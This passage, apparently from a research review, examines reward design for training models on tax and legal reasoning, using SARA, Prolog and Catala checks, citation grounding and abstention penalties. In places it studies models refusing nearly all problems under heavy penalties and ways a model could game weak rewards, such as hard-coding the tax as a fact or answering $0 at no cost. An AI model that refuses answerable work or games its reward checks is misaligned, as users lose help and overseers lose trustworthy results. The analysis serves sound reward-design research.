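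A larger reward for the checked verdict did not always help. In another task, two models had to say whether a program was correct or buggy. A verdict of "correct" earned b without a check, while a verdict of "buggy" required an input that made the program fail. At a ratio of 3, the models became good at spotting bugs but called only 45% and 52% of the correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%. The push toward "buggy" on some programs had also affected their verdicts on others. Similarly, rewarding a legal model too much for saying that the sources do not settle a question could lead it to say so when they do.

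Bottman and Oblomkov also tested abstention directly, on school mathematics problems, with a model that was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 3 for wrong answers, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it learned to refuse nearly every problem in both runs, apparently because answering lost points on average. A model that could estimate its chance of being right exactly would have kept answering the problems where that chance was above 90%.

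They suggest starting with a generous reward and tightening it once the model's success rate has risen, which worked in their Datalog experiments. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty and increase it, but they did not test that.

The setting is far from law. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, many of the results come from a single run, and the tasks had exact answers. A program can prove that a list of logical consequences is complete, but nothing comparable exists for an argument that a taxpayer had a reasonable excuse. More generally, a developer should measure how often the model can currently earn the checked reward before setting the size of an unchecked one.

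### What a useful abstention looks like in law

"I can't answer that" is rarely the best response to a legal question. Often the model can state the rule, but the question omits a fact needed to apply it. If a homeowner asks how much of her gain is exempt without saying whether she has recently sold another home, a useful response tells her that the answer depends on whether she has.

A conditional answer goes further by setting out the possible cases, so she can work out which applies to her. It might state that she can exempt up to $250,000 if she is single, meets the ownership and residence test, and has not used the exemption on another home in the past two years. If she has, she will usually get nothing, though a move for work or health can entitle her to a reduced amount.

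Conflicting authorities need a different kind of answer. If two First-tier Tribunal decisions reach opposite results on similar facts and no higher court has ruled, a good answer cites both, explains that neither binds the next tribunal, and identifies which has facts closer to the case at hand. Such an answer is also easier to check than a bare statement that the law is unclear, because a program can look up both decisions and test whether each supports the position attributed to it.

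The rewards described above would handle these responses badly. Ground-GRPO identifies a refusal by its similarity to one standard sentence of apology, and gives no reward to a refusal that scores below 0.85. A response that explains which fact is missing could easily score lower. The three-way score has no category for a conditional answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete categories, and that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question.

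A model rewarded for conditional answers could attach conditions to everything. Pairs of questions would help prevent this. One version of the question leaves out whether the homeowner has sold another home, and the other states that she hasn't. The scores below are one possible scale.

| Response | Fact missing | Fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "$250,000" | −3 | 1 |
| "I can't answer that" | 0 | 0 |
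| Asks about earlier sales | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gives the answer for each case | 1 | 0.5 |

A model that always answers $250,000 would score −2 on the pair, and one that always gives both cases would score 1.5. To score the maximum of 2, a model must give both cases when the fact is missing and a direct answer when it isn't.

### The cost of a refusal and the cost of an error

The right penalty depends on what happens to the user. A refusal is needless only if the model would have been right, so its expected cost is p times the cost of a needless refusal. The expected cost of answering is (1 − p) times the cost of an error. The two are equal at the threshold derived earlier if the penalty is:

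c = cost of a wrong answer ÷ cost of a needless refusal

Suppose a single homeowner with a gain of $400,000 prepares her own tax return. If the model wrongly gives her the $500,000 limit for couples, she will leave out $150,000 of taxable gain. At a 15% rate, she will underpay her tax by $22,500, before interest and penalties. If the model refuses to answer, she might pay an adviser $300. The wrong answer costs 75 times as much as the refusal, so the model should answer only if it is at least 98.7% likely to be right.

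For a tax lawyer who checks every citation, a wrong answer might take 20 minutes to check, while a needless refusal would leave her with an hour of research. The ratio is one-third, so the threshold for answering is 25%. A model trained to that threshold would be dangerous for the homeowner, and one trained for the homeowner would waste the lawyer's time.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set penalties by real-world harm, because the harm varies with the problem and the user. Stating the threshold in the prompt would partly solve this, because one model could then serve both users if it had been trained on a range of thresholds. But a penalty of 75 is far above the 9 at which Bottman and Oblomkov's small model stopped answering, so a developer could not safely impose it from the start. It would also be hard to verify that a model meets the corresponding threshold of 98.7%.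 A model exactly at that threshold would make only one or two mistakes in 100 answers, so distinguishing it from one that was right 97% of the time would take many hundreds of test questions.

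## Checking a tax derivation as well as its citations

Alice earned $39,212 in 2017. She married Bob on 3 February that year, he had no income, and they filed separate returns. Under a simplified version of four sections of the Internal Revenue Code, her tax works out like this:

1. Section 7703 treats her as married for 2017, because she was married at the end of the year.
2. Section 63 gives her a standard deduction of $3,000.
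3. Section 151 gives her a $2,000 exemption for herself and another $2,000 for Bob, because he had no income and they did not file jointly. Her taxable income is $39,212 less $7,000, or $32,212.
4. Section 1 sets the tax for a married person filing separately at $2,767.50 plus 28% of taxable income above $18,450. That comes to $6,621.

The four answers below cite the same four sections, all real and relevant, and all four answers are wrong.

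| Mistake | What the model does | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Missed exception | Leaves out the exemption for Bob | $7,181 |
| Misread definition | Treats Alice as single because she was unmarried on 1 January | $6,706 |
| Wrong order | Works out the tax on her full income, then takes the $7,000 off the tax | $1,581 |
| Arithmetic slip | Writes 28% of $13,762 as $3,353.36 instead of $3,853.36 | $6,121 |

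A stricter list that names subsections would catch the second mistake, because the model would cite section 1(c), which sets the rates for single people, instead of section 1(d). It would not catch the first, because section 151(b) contains both exemptions.

### SARA

Alice's case comes from the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme introduced in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They simplified nine sections of the Code so that the sections refer only to one another. For each subsection they wrote one case where it applies and one where it doesn't, which gave 276 yes-or-no questions. They then combined pairs of these cases to make 100 more, in which the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The answers differ from current law, partly because of the simplification and partly because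 Congress has since amended or repealed some of the provisions.

Holzenberger and colleagues also wrote the statutes and cases in Prolog, a programming language that works out what follows from a set of rules and facts. Their program answers every question correctly. Software can therefore check a model's final figure, check whether a particular subsection applies, and recalculate the answer when a fact or rate changes. SARA covers only part of a tax lawyer's work, since it includes no regulations or court decisions.

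### Turning a tax problem into a program

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested language models on the 100 tax calculations. They did not train any of them. They compared three methods:

- **Direct.** The model reads the statutes and the case and calculates the tax itself.
- **Law and facts.** The model translates the relevant rules and the facts into Prolog, and a solver runs the program.
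- **Facts only.** The model translates only the facts, and the solver combines them with the statutes that people had already coded. The prompt includes the five most similar cases with their correct translations.

If a program fails to run, gives its result in the wrong format or takes more than ten seconds, the system counts the case as unanswered and leaves it to a human. An answer is right only if it matches the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

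Four pairs of models took part, each with one model tuned for chat and one for step-by-step reasoning, along with GPT-5. These are the results for the OpenAI models:

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Cost per return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | Law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | Facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
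| o3 (reasoning) | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 (reasoning) | Facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | Facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

Requiring the models to write the law as code reduced wrong answers for all three, but only o3 got more right. GPT-5 got 23 fewer right, mostly because a third of its programs failed. With the statutes already coded, all three got at least 81 right, but that method depends on people having encoded the law correctly.

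A program that runs can easily compute the wrong tax. When GPT-4.1 had to translate the law as well, 70 of its programs produced an answer, and 31 of those answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote 19 programs that produced an answer, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Rewarding that model only for code that runs would mostly reinforce programs that compute the wrong tax.

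#### What a mistake costs

The last column gives an estimate of what a firm would have to charge per return to break even if it covered its customers' losses. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overstated. If it understates the tax by more than both $5,000 and 10% of the tax owed, the cost is the penalty in section 6662 of the Code, 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. An unanswered case costs $270, the Internal Revenue Service's estimate of what the average American spends on filing.

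In Alice's case, missing the exemption for Bob would cost $560, and taking the deductions off the tax would cost $1,008. The arithmetic slip would cost nothing, because it makes the tax only $500 too low. Ignoring an error that small is reasonable when estimating a firm's liabilities, but the formula would make a poor training reward. A model could answer $0 for anyone who owed $5,000 or less at no cost, while refusing to answer would cost $270.

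The formula shows that the number of errors is a poor measure of harm. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 made almost the same number of mistakes when translating only the facts, but GPT-4.1's mistakes cost about $234 per return and GPT-5's about $2. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain, because a few large errors account for most of it.

Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only when two attempts agreed. In their discussion, they credit this method with the lowest cost, $15.78 per return, but their results list that figure for a single GPT-5 attempt and $29.28 for two. The $13.50 difference is exactly the cost of the five extra unanswered cases. The second attempt also removed three wrong answers, which a taxpayer might prefer not to file even though they evidently cost nothing under the formula.

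### Newer tests on tax

SARA has been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen its cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested this by asking models to pick out the original wording of a SARA case from among close paraphrases. The estimated share of cases recognised ranged from about 25% for GPT-4o to about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro. Recognising the wording doesn't prove that a model has memorised the answers, so the researchers also changed the numbers in the rules and cases and recalculated the answers with the Prolog program.

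They ran 12 models on both versions, either answering directly or translating only the facts. These are averages of the scores they report, in per cent:

| Type of question | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Prolog, original | Prolog, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much tax is owed | 58 | 50 | 83 | 80 |
| Yes-or-no, with arithmetic | 93 | 78 | 94 | 92 |

Scores for direct answers fell more after the changes, as would be expected if models had partly memorised the originals. Some of the fall on yes-or-no questions is probably also because the altered set includes false statements whose tax figures are only 1% to 5% away from the correct amount, which a model doing rough arithmetic could easily accept. On yes-or-no questions without arithmetic, translation averaged 79%, compared with 89% for direct answers.

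SARA also simplifies the law, and real returns involve rules that a model may miss. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 51 invented federal returns. In one of them, Claude Opus 4 found the correct taxable income, $26,000, and applied the correct rates, 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the rest, to get $2,789. But the official instructions require anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792. The best model got 32% of the returns exactly right, or 52% if each line could be off by up to $5.

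In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (October 2026) had models turn tax forms and their instructions into code, with one small function for each box on a form. They ran the code on returns with known answers, and when a box came out wrong, the model rewrote that box's function. They then tested the finished code on separate returns from TaxCalcBench. GPT-6 got 38% of returns right when it calculated them directly and 66% with web search. Its code got 95% right at the first attempt and 100% after repairs.

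The comparison isn't quite exact because the results don't seem to cover the same number of returns. Han and colleagues say they used 51, but the percentages for direct calculation are consistent with 50 returns and those for the code with 40. Pinpointing the faulty box also helped some models more than others, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with the new method (85%) than with ordinary debugging (95%). Han and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a set of test returns does not prove the code correct for every taxpayer.

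#### Training a model to write the programs

All these tests used models without further training, whereas Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, trained Qwen2.5-32B. They tried supervised fine-tuning, preference training and a variant of GRPO whose reward took account of the predicates (named facts and relations) in the model's Prolog. The model had to write both the rules and the facts. They tested it on 35 of SARA's hardest tax calculations, which they had kept out of training.

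No version of the model got even 10% of the hard tax cases right. With no worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model wrote correct programs 2.2% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 6.2%, a gain well within the margin of error. One likely reason for the weak result is that GRPO had almost no correct programs to reinforce. The same training did much more for airline baggage fees, where fine-tuning and GRPO raised the accuracy of programs written with examples in the prompt from 15.9% to 55.2%. Much stronger models also got most of the hard tax cases wrong, and the best score was o3's 44.4%.

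Dou and colleagues also examined the hard tax cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in every attempt. With no examples in the prompt, 52% of the errors were wrong facts, such as the wrong filing status, 35% were wrong rules, and 13% were numerical. None were ordinary programming bugs, and adding examples raised that share to only 6%. Checking that the code runs would therefore miss most of these errors.

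### Formally verified law as a reward

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes a stricter check on the code. The model would translate a statute into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language designed for law. Catala lets a programmer write a general rule followed by its exceptions, as statutes do. If two exceptions apply at once, the program reports a conflict instead of choosing between them, and if no rule applies, it reports a gap.

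A small program called the kernel then checks the code without using a language model. It checks that each operation uses the right kind of data, which catches errors such as adding a date to a sum of money, and looks for conflicts and gaps. It also tests general statements such as "the tax is never negative" by searching for a counterexample. If a solver proves that none exists, the statement holds for every taxpayer. The last check runs the code on worked examples with known answers.

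The proposed GRPO reward gives a program full marks if it passes the data checks and the test suite, partial credit if it passes only the data checks, and zero if it fails both. Experts would still have to write the first collection of encoded statutes, supply the worked examples, choose the general statements to prove, and correct the model's hardest failures.

The kernel proves only that a result follows from the rules as encoded, although Heydari and Leowald call it a "perfect reward signal". Suppose a model encodes section 151 but omits the condition that the spouse has no income, so that a married person filing separately always gets an exemption for their spouse. The code uses the right kinds of data, never produces a negative tax, and gives Alice the correct $6,621. It gets full marks unless the test suite includes a spouse with an income. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge this gap between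 the law and its encoding, and suggest generating many more test inputs by computer. That would help, but somebody would still need to know the right answer for each input.

For questions of judgement, such as whether a taxpayer had a reasonable excuse, the kernel could confirm only that the argument covers each required step and that the steps connect.

The paper reports no training run and no comparison with existing systems. As evidence that models can translate tax law into code, it cites an earlier experiment in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's Catala code for French tax law was syntactically valid. That result does not show that the code states the law correctly.

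### Tax problems that contradict themselves

Every method so far assumes that the taxpayer's facts are consistent. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into SARA cases to test whether models would notice. They picked a fact about marriage, filing status or dependants, looked up its opposite in a fixed table, and added that as a new sentence at least one sentence away from the original. After manual review, they had 108 contradictory versions of 59 cases. In Alice's case, the new sentence says that she and Bob filed jointly, which would lower the tax to roughly $4,400.

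The models could return a dollar amount or decline to answer. Later, in a separate request, the same models had to check whether the facts were complete and consistent, without calculating anything. Four of the six models were good at the original problems:

| Model | Solved original cases (within 10%) | Declined to answer contradictory cases | Gave the original answer anyway | Noticed the contradiction when asked to check |
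|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

In Alice's case, GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621, but when asked to check the facts, it correctly identified the conflict between the joint and separate returns. So in most of these failures, the model is able to detect the contradiction. The failures come partly from the request, which asks for a figure without a separate step for checking the facts.

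The models handled missing facts better. When Sadowski and Chudziak removed a necessary amount, such as Alice's income, the four models declined to answer between 27% and 92% of the time and almost never gave the original answer.

For these four models, adding a request to check the facts, and declining whenever the model reported a contradiction, raised the rate of declining contradictory cases to between 77% and 83%. This reduced accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 points. Solving each problem three times and declining when the answers disagreed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictory cases, although several of the models ran with settings that make repeated answers nearly identical. The two-attempt method that Jurayj and colleagues used may also miss contradictions, because both attempts can ignore the same conflict.

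The check worked best on filing status, where it caught at least 94% of contradictions, and worst on dependants, where it caught between 30% and 59%. Some of those misses are defensible, because "has a child" and "has no dependants" can both be true if the child doesn't count as a dependant.

Even when the facts are coded in Prolog, a program can contain two conflicting filing statuses and still return a figure, unless someone has written a rule that forbids the combination. Training only on consistent cases would also never reward a model for noticing a contradiction. Sadowski and Chudziak did not train on their contradictory cases, but a developer could, by rewarding the model for declining those cases and solving the original versions.

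### Rewarding the figure, the citations or the derivation

The simplest tax rewards would check whether the final figure is right, whether the answer cites the right sections, or whether the derivation runs as code. The table compares them on some possible faults in an answer about Alice.

| Fault | Right figure | Right sections | Code that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the exemption for Bob | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
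| Treats Alice as single | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Takes the deductions off the tax | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Arithmetic slip | Catches it | Misses it | Prevents it |
| Allows the exemption without checking Bob's income | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Cites an invented section beside the right figure | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |

The final figure is the best single check if the developer knows the right answer. However, checking only that figure still rewards a right answer reached by wrong steps, such as two errors that cancel out, or the fifth row, where the model left out a condition that happened to be true. Checking intermediate amounts, as Han and colleagues did for each box on a form, would catch most errors that cancel out. It would not catch the missing condition, because every amount in Alice's case is correct.

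If the derivation is written as code, the solver can rerun it on a different taxpayer without asking the model again. If Bob had earned $5,000, Alice would lose the exemption for him and owe $7,181, but the faulty program would still return $6,621. Testing a second case also catches a one-line program that states the tax as a fact. That program runs and gives the right figure, so it would earn full marks from a reward that combined those two checks on a single case.

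For SARA, a developer could therefore require each program to give the right figure for the original case and several altered ones, and penalize invented or irrelevant citations. Kordjamshidi and colleagues have shown how to produce the altered cases. No one appears to have trained a model with this combination, and Dou and colleagues' results suggest that a small model would need to train on easier problems first.

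Even this reward would train a model to misread the law if the expected answers were based on a misreading. SARA's altered answers come from the dataset's own Prolog code, and Column Tax, the company behind TaxCalcBench, verified the expected returns with its own tax software. A model that reproduced an error in either would score perfectly. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) points out that earlier studies compared coded rules with official software, calculators, the encodings themselves or a single official outcome. None used independent records of real outcomes under successive versions of the law. Such records might expose a mistake shared by the code and its answer key.

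## Why a supported answer can still be wrong in law

In October 2024 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published Revenue Procedure 2024-40, which set the 2025 standard deduction for a single filer at $15,000. The standard deduction is the amount a taxpayer can subtract from income without listing any expenses. An Act of Congress signed on July 4, 2025 raised the single filer's deduction for 2025 to $15,750. The IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* page confirms the new figure and the date.

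A model that now answers "$15,000" and cites section 2.15(1) of the 2024 document would pass most of the checks described so far. The document exists, it covers the right deduction and tax year, and its text entails the claim. A filer in the 22% bracket who followed the answer would overpay by $165. A business could lose far more, because the same Act doubled the 2025 limit on equipment costs it could deduct at once, from $1,250,000 to $2,500,000.

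The £6,000 capital gains exemption was easier to catch, because that text applied to a different tax year. Here a filter on the tax year lets the old text through. The checker needs two dates, the year the tax is for and the day someone asks about it:

| Date of the question | Tax year | Single filer's standard deduction |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2025 | 2025 | $15,000 |
| August 1, 2025 | 2025 | $15,750 |
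| December 1, 2025 | 2026 | $16,100 |

The developer's answer key can fail in the same way. An expert who wrote "$15,000" in June 2025 was right, but training on that answer in August would have taught the model an error.

The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) removed the 2024 document's section 2.15(1), which contains the $15,000 figure, but not section 2.15(2), which limits the deduction for dependants. Each paragraph's validity therefore has to be marked separately, rather than marking the whole document as out of date. Better data could close most of this gap if it recorded when each paragraph took effect, when it stopped applying, and which statute controls it.

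### Overruled decisions and the Ukrainian citation graph

A court can overrule an earlier decision without changing that decision's text. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not make a seller collect tax on sales to its residents unless the seller had a physical presence there. The court overruled that rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018). If a model cites *Quill* to tell an online retailer that it need not collect the tax in states where it has no physical presence, *Quill*'s text fully supports the answer, but the rule is no longer law.

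A citator such as KeyCite would flag this. But *Quill* also contained a ruling on due process that *Wayfair* did not reject, so penalising every citation to a flagged case would penalise some sound ones. A program also can't assume that when a case is overruled, every decision that relied on it is overruled too. *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. When the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024, it said that earlier decisions reached under that rule still stood. Citator data can identify the cases that need checking, but someone has to read them to determine which rulings are still good law.

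Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, proposes a check that includes validity over time. It uses a citation graph, a set of records linking Ukrainian court decisions to the statute articles they cite. Each citation in an answer gets three marks of 0 or 1: for existence, if the article appears in the graph; for relevance, if a decision on a similar question cites it; and for validity, if it was in force on the date in question. The score for a citation is:

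quality = existence × (relevance + validity) ÷ 2

An answer's score is the average over its citations. An invented article scores 0 because the formula multiplies by existence, but a relevant article that the legislature has repealed still scores 0.5. An American version of this formula would therefore give the $15,000 answer 0.5. If the formula multiplied all three marks together, that answer would score 0.

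Ovcharov computed only the existence mark, which turned out to depend mainly on the size of the graph. Four commercial models each answered 100 legal questions. The models averaged between 0.79 and 0.86 when their answers were checked against a graph of about 467,000 citation records, and between 0.989 and 0.999 when the same answers were checked against a later graph of 331 million records. Ovcharov had treated the failures as hallucinations in an earlier version of the paper. But when Ovcharov looked up the 54 distinct citations from a fifth system that were missing from the smaller graph, all 54 were real articles. The citations missing from the smaller graph included six consecutive articles of the Customs Code on liability for customs offences, cited in answer to a question about that liability.

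The larger graph rejected only four distinct citations from the models, and these show what an existence check can't distinguish:

- Two were inventions. One was article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at article 193.
- One was a real article of the Labour Code that no decision in the graph had cited.
- The last, article 261 of the Labour Code, is missing from all 37,018 current and historical entries for that code in a separate register of legislation. Parliament may have repealed it, or the register may have a gap. Ovcharov could not tell which.

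A lawyer would treat these four very differently, but they all get an existence mark of 0. A model would also learn little from the larger graph through GRPO, because nearly every answer would get the same score.

Ovcharov did use the graph to train a model, though not on dates. Ovcharov trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,795 pairs of short texts that were identical except for one citation, which a program had corrupted in one version. The trained model preferred the genuine version in 99.7% of validation pairs. But roughly a quarter of the pairs were easy to tell apart, because the false article had a number between 9,000 and 9,999, far above any real one. The corruption labeled "anachronism" swaps in a random article from another code without checking any dates. Ovcharov acknowledges these weaknesses, and did not test whether the trained model cites better law when it writes its own answers.

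Few tests measure this kind of error. *Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) reviews test collections for searching Belgian, Swiss and Indian law and finds that each covers a single point in time. *NitiBench+* is an exception because it gives dates for its statutes.

### Where a source applies and how much it counts

A woman who is moving house buys a home in Edinburgh for £300,000 in May 2025. A model cites the Finance Act 2003 and calculates stamp duty land tax of £5,000. The Act is in force and the rates and arithmetic are correct, but the tax has not applied to land in Scotland since 2015. She instead owes £4,600 in Scottish land and buildings transaction tax. Better data can prevent this kind of error, because the places where a statute applies are written in it and can be stored in a database.

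The question may also leave out the fact that determines which jurisdiction's law applies. The US Tax Court hears cases from the whole country, but under its 1970 decision in *Golsen v. Commissioner* it follows the precedent of the appeals court that would hear the appeal, which usually depends on where the taxpayer lives. If two appeals courts disagree, the Tax Court can decide identical disputes differently for taxpayers in different states. A better database can't supply the taxpayer's residence, so the model has to get it from the user.

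#### Rulings, dissents and remarks

Even a decision from the right court contains much that isn't law. Four of the nine justices dissented in *Wayfair*, arguing that only Congress should change the physical presence rule. If an answer cites *Wayfair* for that proposition, a checker that has the whole document will find supporting words in the dissent, although the court held the opposite. Labelling each opinion as majority, concurrence or dissent, as many databases already do, would prevent this error.

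A judgment has no labels to show which statements are passing remarks, meaning those not needed to decide the case. In *High Trees*, an English case from 1947, a landlord had halved the rent during the war and later sued successfully for the full rent for the second half of 1945. The judge added that the landlord could not have gone back on his promise for the earlier years, when it still applied. That remark did not affect the outcome, but later courts adopted the principle behind it, and lawyers now remember the case mainly for that principle. It takes legal judgment to work out what a court had to decide and how later courts have treated the rest. A language model used as a checker can attempt this, but it would then be doing the same kind of legal reasoning as the model it is meant to check.

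A judgment also repeats arguments that the court never adopts. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) point out that Italian tax judgments often list authorities in the section that reports the parties' arguments, and that the court may ignore them. To extract only the authorities that helped decide each legal issue, they had DeepSeek V3 split 328,605 judgments into separate issues and list the authorities for each, at a total cost of about $1,150.

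A filter then deletes any authority that it can't find in the judgment. It looks first for the same wording, then for the same standard identifier, and finally for the same number with the same year within 100 characters. General principles such as proportionality have no number, so they must have matching words and also appear on a list of 182 principles that two tax experts drew up. Piccioli and colleagues used the filter only to clean up the output, not to train a model.

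The two experts checked the results for 50 judgments:

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities listed | 264 | 228 |
| False | 31 | 2 |
| Share false | 11.7% | 0.9% |

The filter also deleted seven genuine authorities. Twelve of the 31 false ones were phrases that appeared in the judgment but weren't legal principles, so the share the model invented was closer to 7% than 11.7%.

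The two errors that survived had a number and year that matched the judgment, but named the wrong court or other issuing body. Even two such errors matter, because the weight of a decision depends on which court gave it. Matching the court as well would catch such errors. The filter would still accept a case that only the losing side had relied on, and it doesn't check whether an authority is still good law.

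#### Guidance that does not bind

Tax authorities publish far more guidance than law, and the guidance is easier to read, so it is a natural source for a model to quote. In *Bobrow v. Commissioner* (2014), the US Tax Court held that a person can make only one tax-free rollover a year across all their individual retirement accounts. The IRS had advised in its own Publication 590 that the limit applied to each account separately. An answer that repeated this advice would have misstated the law, even though it matched the publication.

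A database can record whether each source is a statute, regulation, court decision or leaflet, and a reward can give more credit to the higher-ranking source, but somebody still has to notice that the sources conflict. Ignoring the publication would also have been wrong. The IRS won the case but announced that it would apply the court's rule only to rollovers made from 2015 onward, which protected other people who had followed the old advice. The best answer in 2014 would have given both the court's rule and the IRS's announcement.

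### What the answer leaves out

A student earned $3,000 in 2025, and her parents can claim her as a dependant. If a model's answer gives the standard deduction for a single filer as $15,750 and cites section 63(c)(7) of the Internal Revenue Code, it quotes the current statute accurately. But section 63(c)(5) limits a dependant's deduction to the larger of $1,350 and her earnings plus $450, so she gets $3,450. The definitions in section 152 determine whether she is a dependant.

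An omission can also make the deduction in an answer too low. For 2025, a single 70-year-old can add $2,000 to the standard deduction for age, and the 2025 Act created a separate deduction of up to $6,000 for people aged 65 and over, subject to income limits. If he asks what he can deduct without itemizing, an answer of $17,750 would have support for every figure but could still be $6,000 too low.

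Better data would help with both, because a program can follow a statute's cross-references and definitions and add the linked sections to the prompt. But statutes do not always point to their exceptions, and a program that followed every link in the tax code would fill the prompt with irrelevant sections. Choosing the relevant ones takes some understanding of the taxpayer's position.

Contrary case law is even harder to account for. In *Gonzalez-Servin v. Ford Motor Co.* (2011), the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court criticised a lawyer for ignoring one of its recent decisions that went against his position, even after his opponents had relied on it. Such a brief could still cite only real, current cases and describe them accurately.

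Existence and entailment checks start from the citations in the answer, so they can't detect a relevant decision that the answer omits. A brief that cites only one favourable case can have perfect citation precision. Measuring recall requires a list of the authorities the answer should have cited, and whoever compiles that list may also miss some. A second model could search for authorities on the other side and check whether the answer deals with them. That would catch some omissions, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that nothing exists. If the reward counted only the number of opposing cases cited, the model being trained would also learn to add weak ones.

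The Italian study gives some idea of how much a clean set of citations can leave out. Each expert examined 35 judgments. After filtering, fewer than 1% of the authorities were false, but there were many gaps:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the expert's issues that the model found | 69.9% | 82.3% |
| Share of the expert's authorities that it listed on those issues | 70.3% | 80.6% |
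| Rough share of all authorities found | 49% | 66% |

The last row is the product of the two above it, on the assumption that the missed issues had about as many authorities as the others. Part of the shortfall comes from the prompt, which asked for only the main issues, typically one or two. Even so, between a third and a half of the relevant authorities may be missing, and the filter's 0.9% does not reflect this. The experts could measure the shortfall only because they read each judgment and made their own lists.

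### When competent lawyers disagree

Under section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code, a transaction has economic substance only if it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from the tax effects, and the taxpayer had a substantial purpose other than saving tax. A model can quote both conditions correctly and still be unable to get the answer from the text alone, because the text doesn't define "meaningful" or "substantial".

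Judges had trouble with such questions long before Congress wrote the definition in 2010. In *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States*, a bank sold its new headquarters to a company and leased it back, and the company claimed the owner's tax deductions. The government argued that the bank was the real owner. Looking at the same transaction, the trial court sided with the company, the appeals court sided with the government, and the Supreme Court sided with the company in 1978 by seven votes to two.

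The UK test for a reasonable excuse, which Felicity Harber relied on, also requires judgment. In *Perrin v HMRC* (2018), the Upper Tribunal told tribunals to establish the facts behind the excuse, decide whether they objectively gave that taxpayer a reasonable excuse, and then ask whether the taxpayer put matters right without unreasonable delay once the excuse ended. A checker can confirm that an answer follows these steps, but not that its conclusion is right. Tribunals have both accepted and rejected the excuse that a parent did not know their income made them liable to a tax charge on child benefit.

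When lawyers disagree about a question, the obvious ways to score an answer all train the model to sound more certain than it should. For example, six out of ten tax lawyers might consider an excuse reasonable, while the other four do not.

| Answer | 1 for the majority view | Share of lawyers who agree | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The excuse is reasonable" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| "The excuse is not reasonable" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
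| "There is a 60% chance that it is reasonable" | No score | No score | 0.76 |

If 60% of lawyers would answer yes to a question, rewarding the majority view teaches the model to say yes without qualification. Rewarding an answer by the share of lawyers who agree with it has the same effect, because a flat yes still earns the most. A reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, avoids this. It is 1 minus the squared gap between the model's stated probability of yes and each lawyer's answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average reward is highest when the model states 60%.

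This addresses only the conclusion. The grounding reward could then give credit for the parts a checker can verify: the strongest authority on each side, the court it came from, whether it is still good law, and an accurate account of what it decided. It would give no credit for choosing a side. None of the legal rewards described so far works like this.

US tax regulations already contain something close to a marking scheme for such answers. A taxpayer can avoid some penalties if there was "substantial authority" for her position. The regulations require the authorities for the position to be weighed against those opposing it, give more weight to some kinds of source than others, and discount those that a court or legislature has since overridden. Under these rules, two opposing positions can both have substantial authority. A developer could use that structure to organise an answer, but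 weighing the authorities would still require judgment.

Results from the Italian experts suggest that a reward for citing the right authorities on a stated issue would be more reliable than a reward for spotting the right issues. Both experts read the same 20 judgments. One identified 47 legal issues and the other 37, all of which were among the 47. If the first expert had written the answer key, the second would have scored only 79% for recall on issues. But when both worked from the same statement of an issue, their lists of relevant authorities were almost identical, with an F1 of 97.1%. The two had also written the guidelines together and practised on other judgments, so lawyers who had never met would probably agree less.

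### Getting hold of the current text

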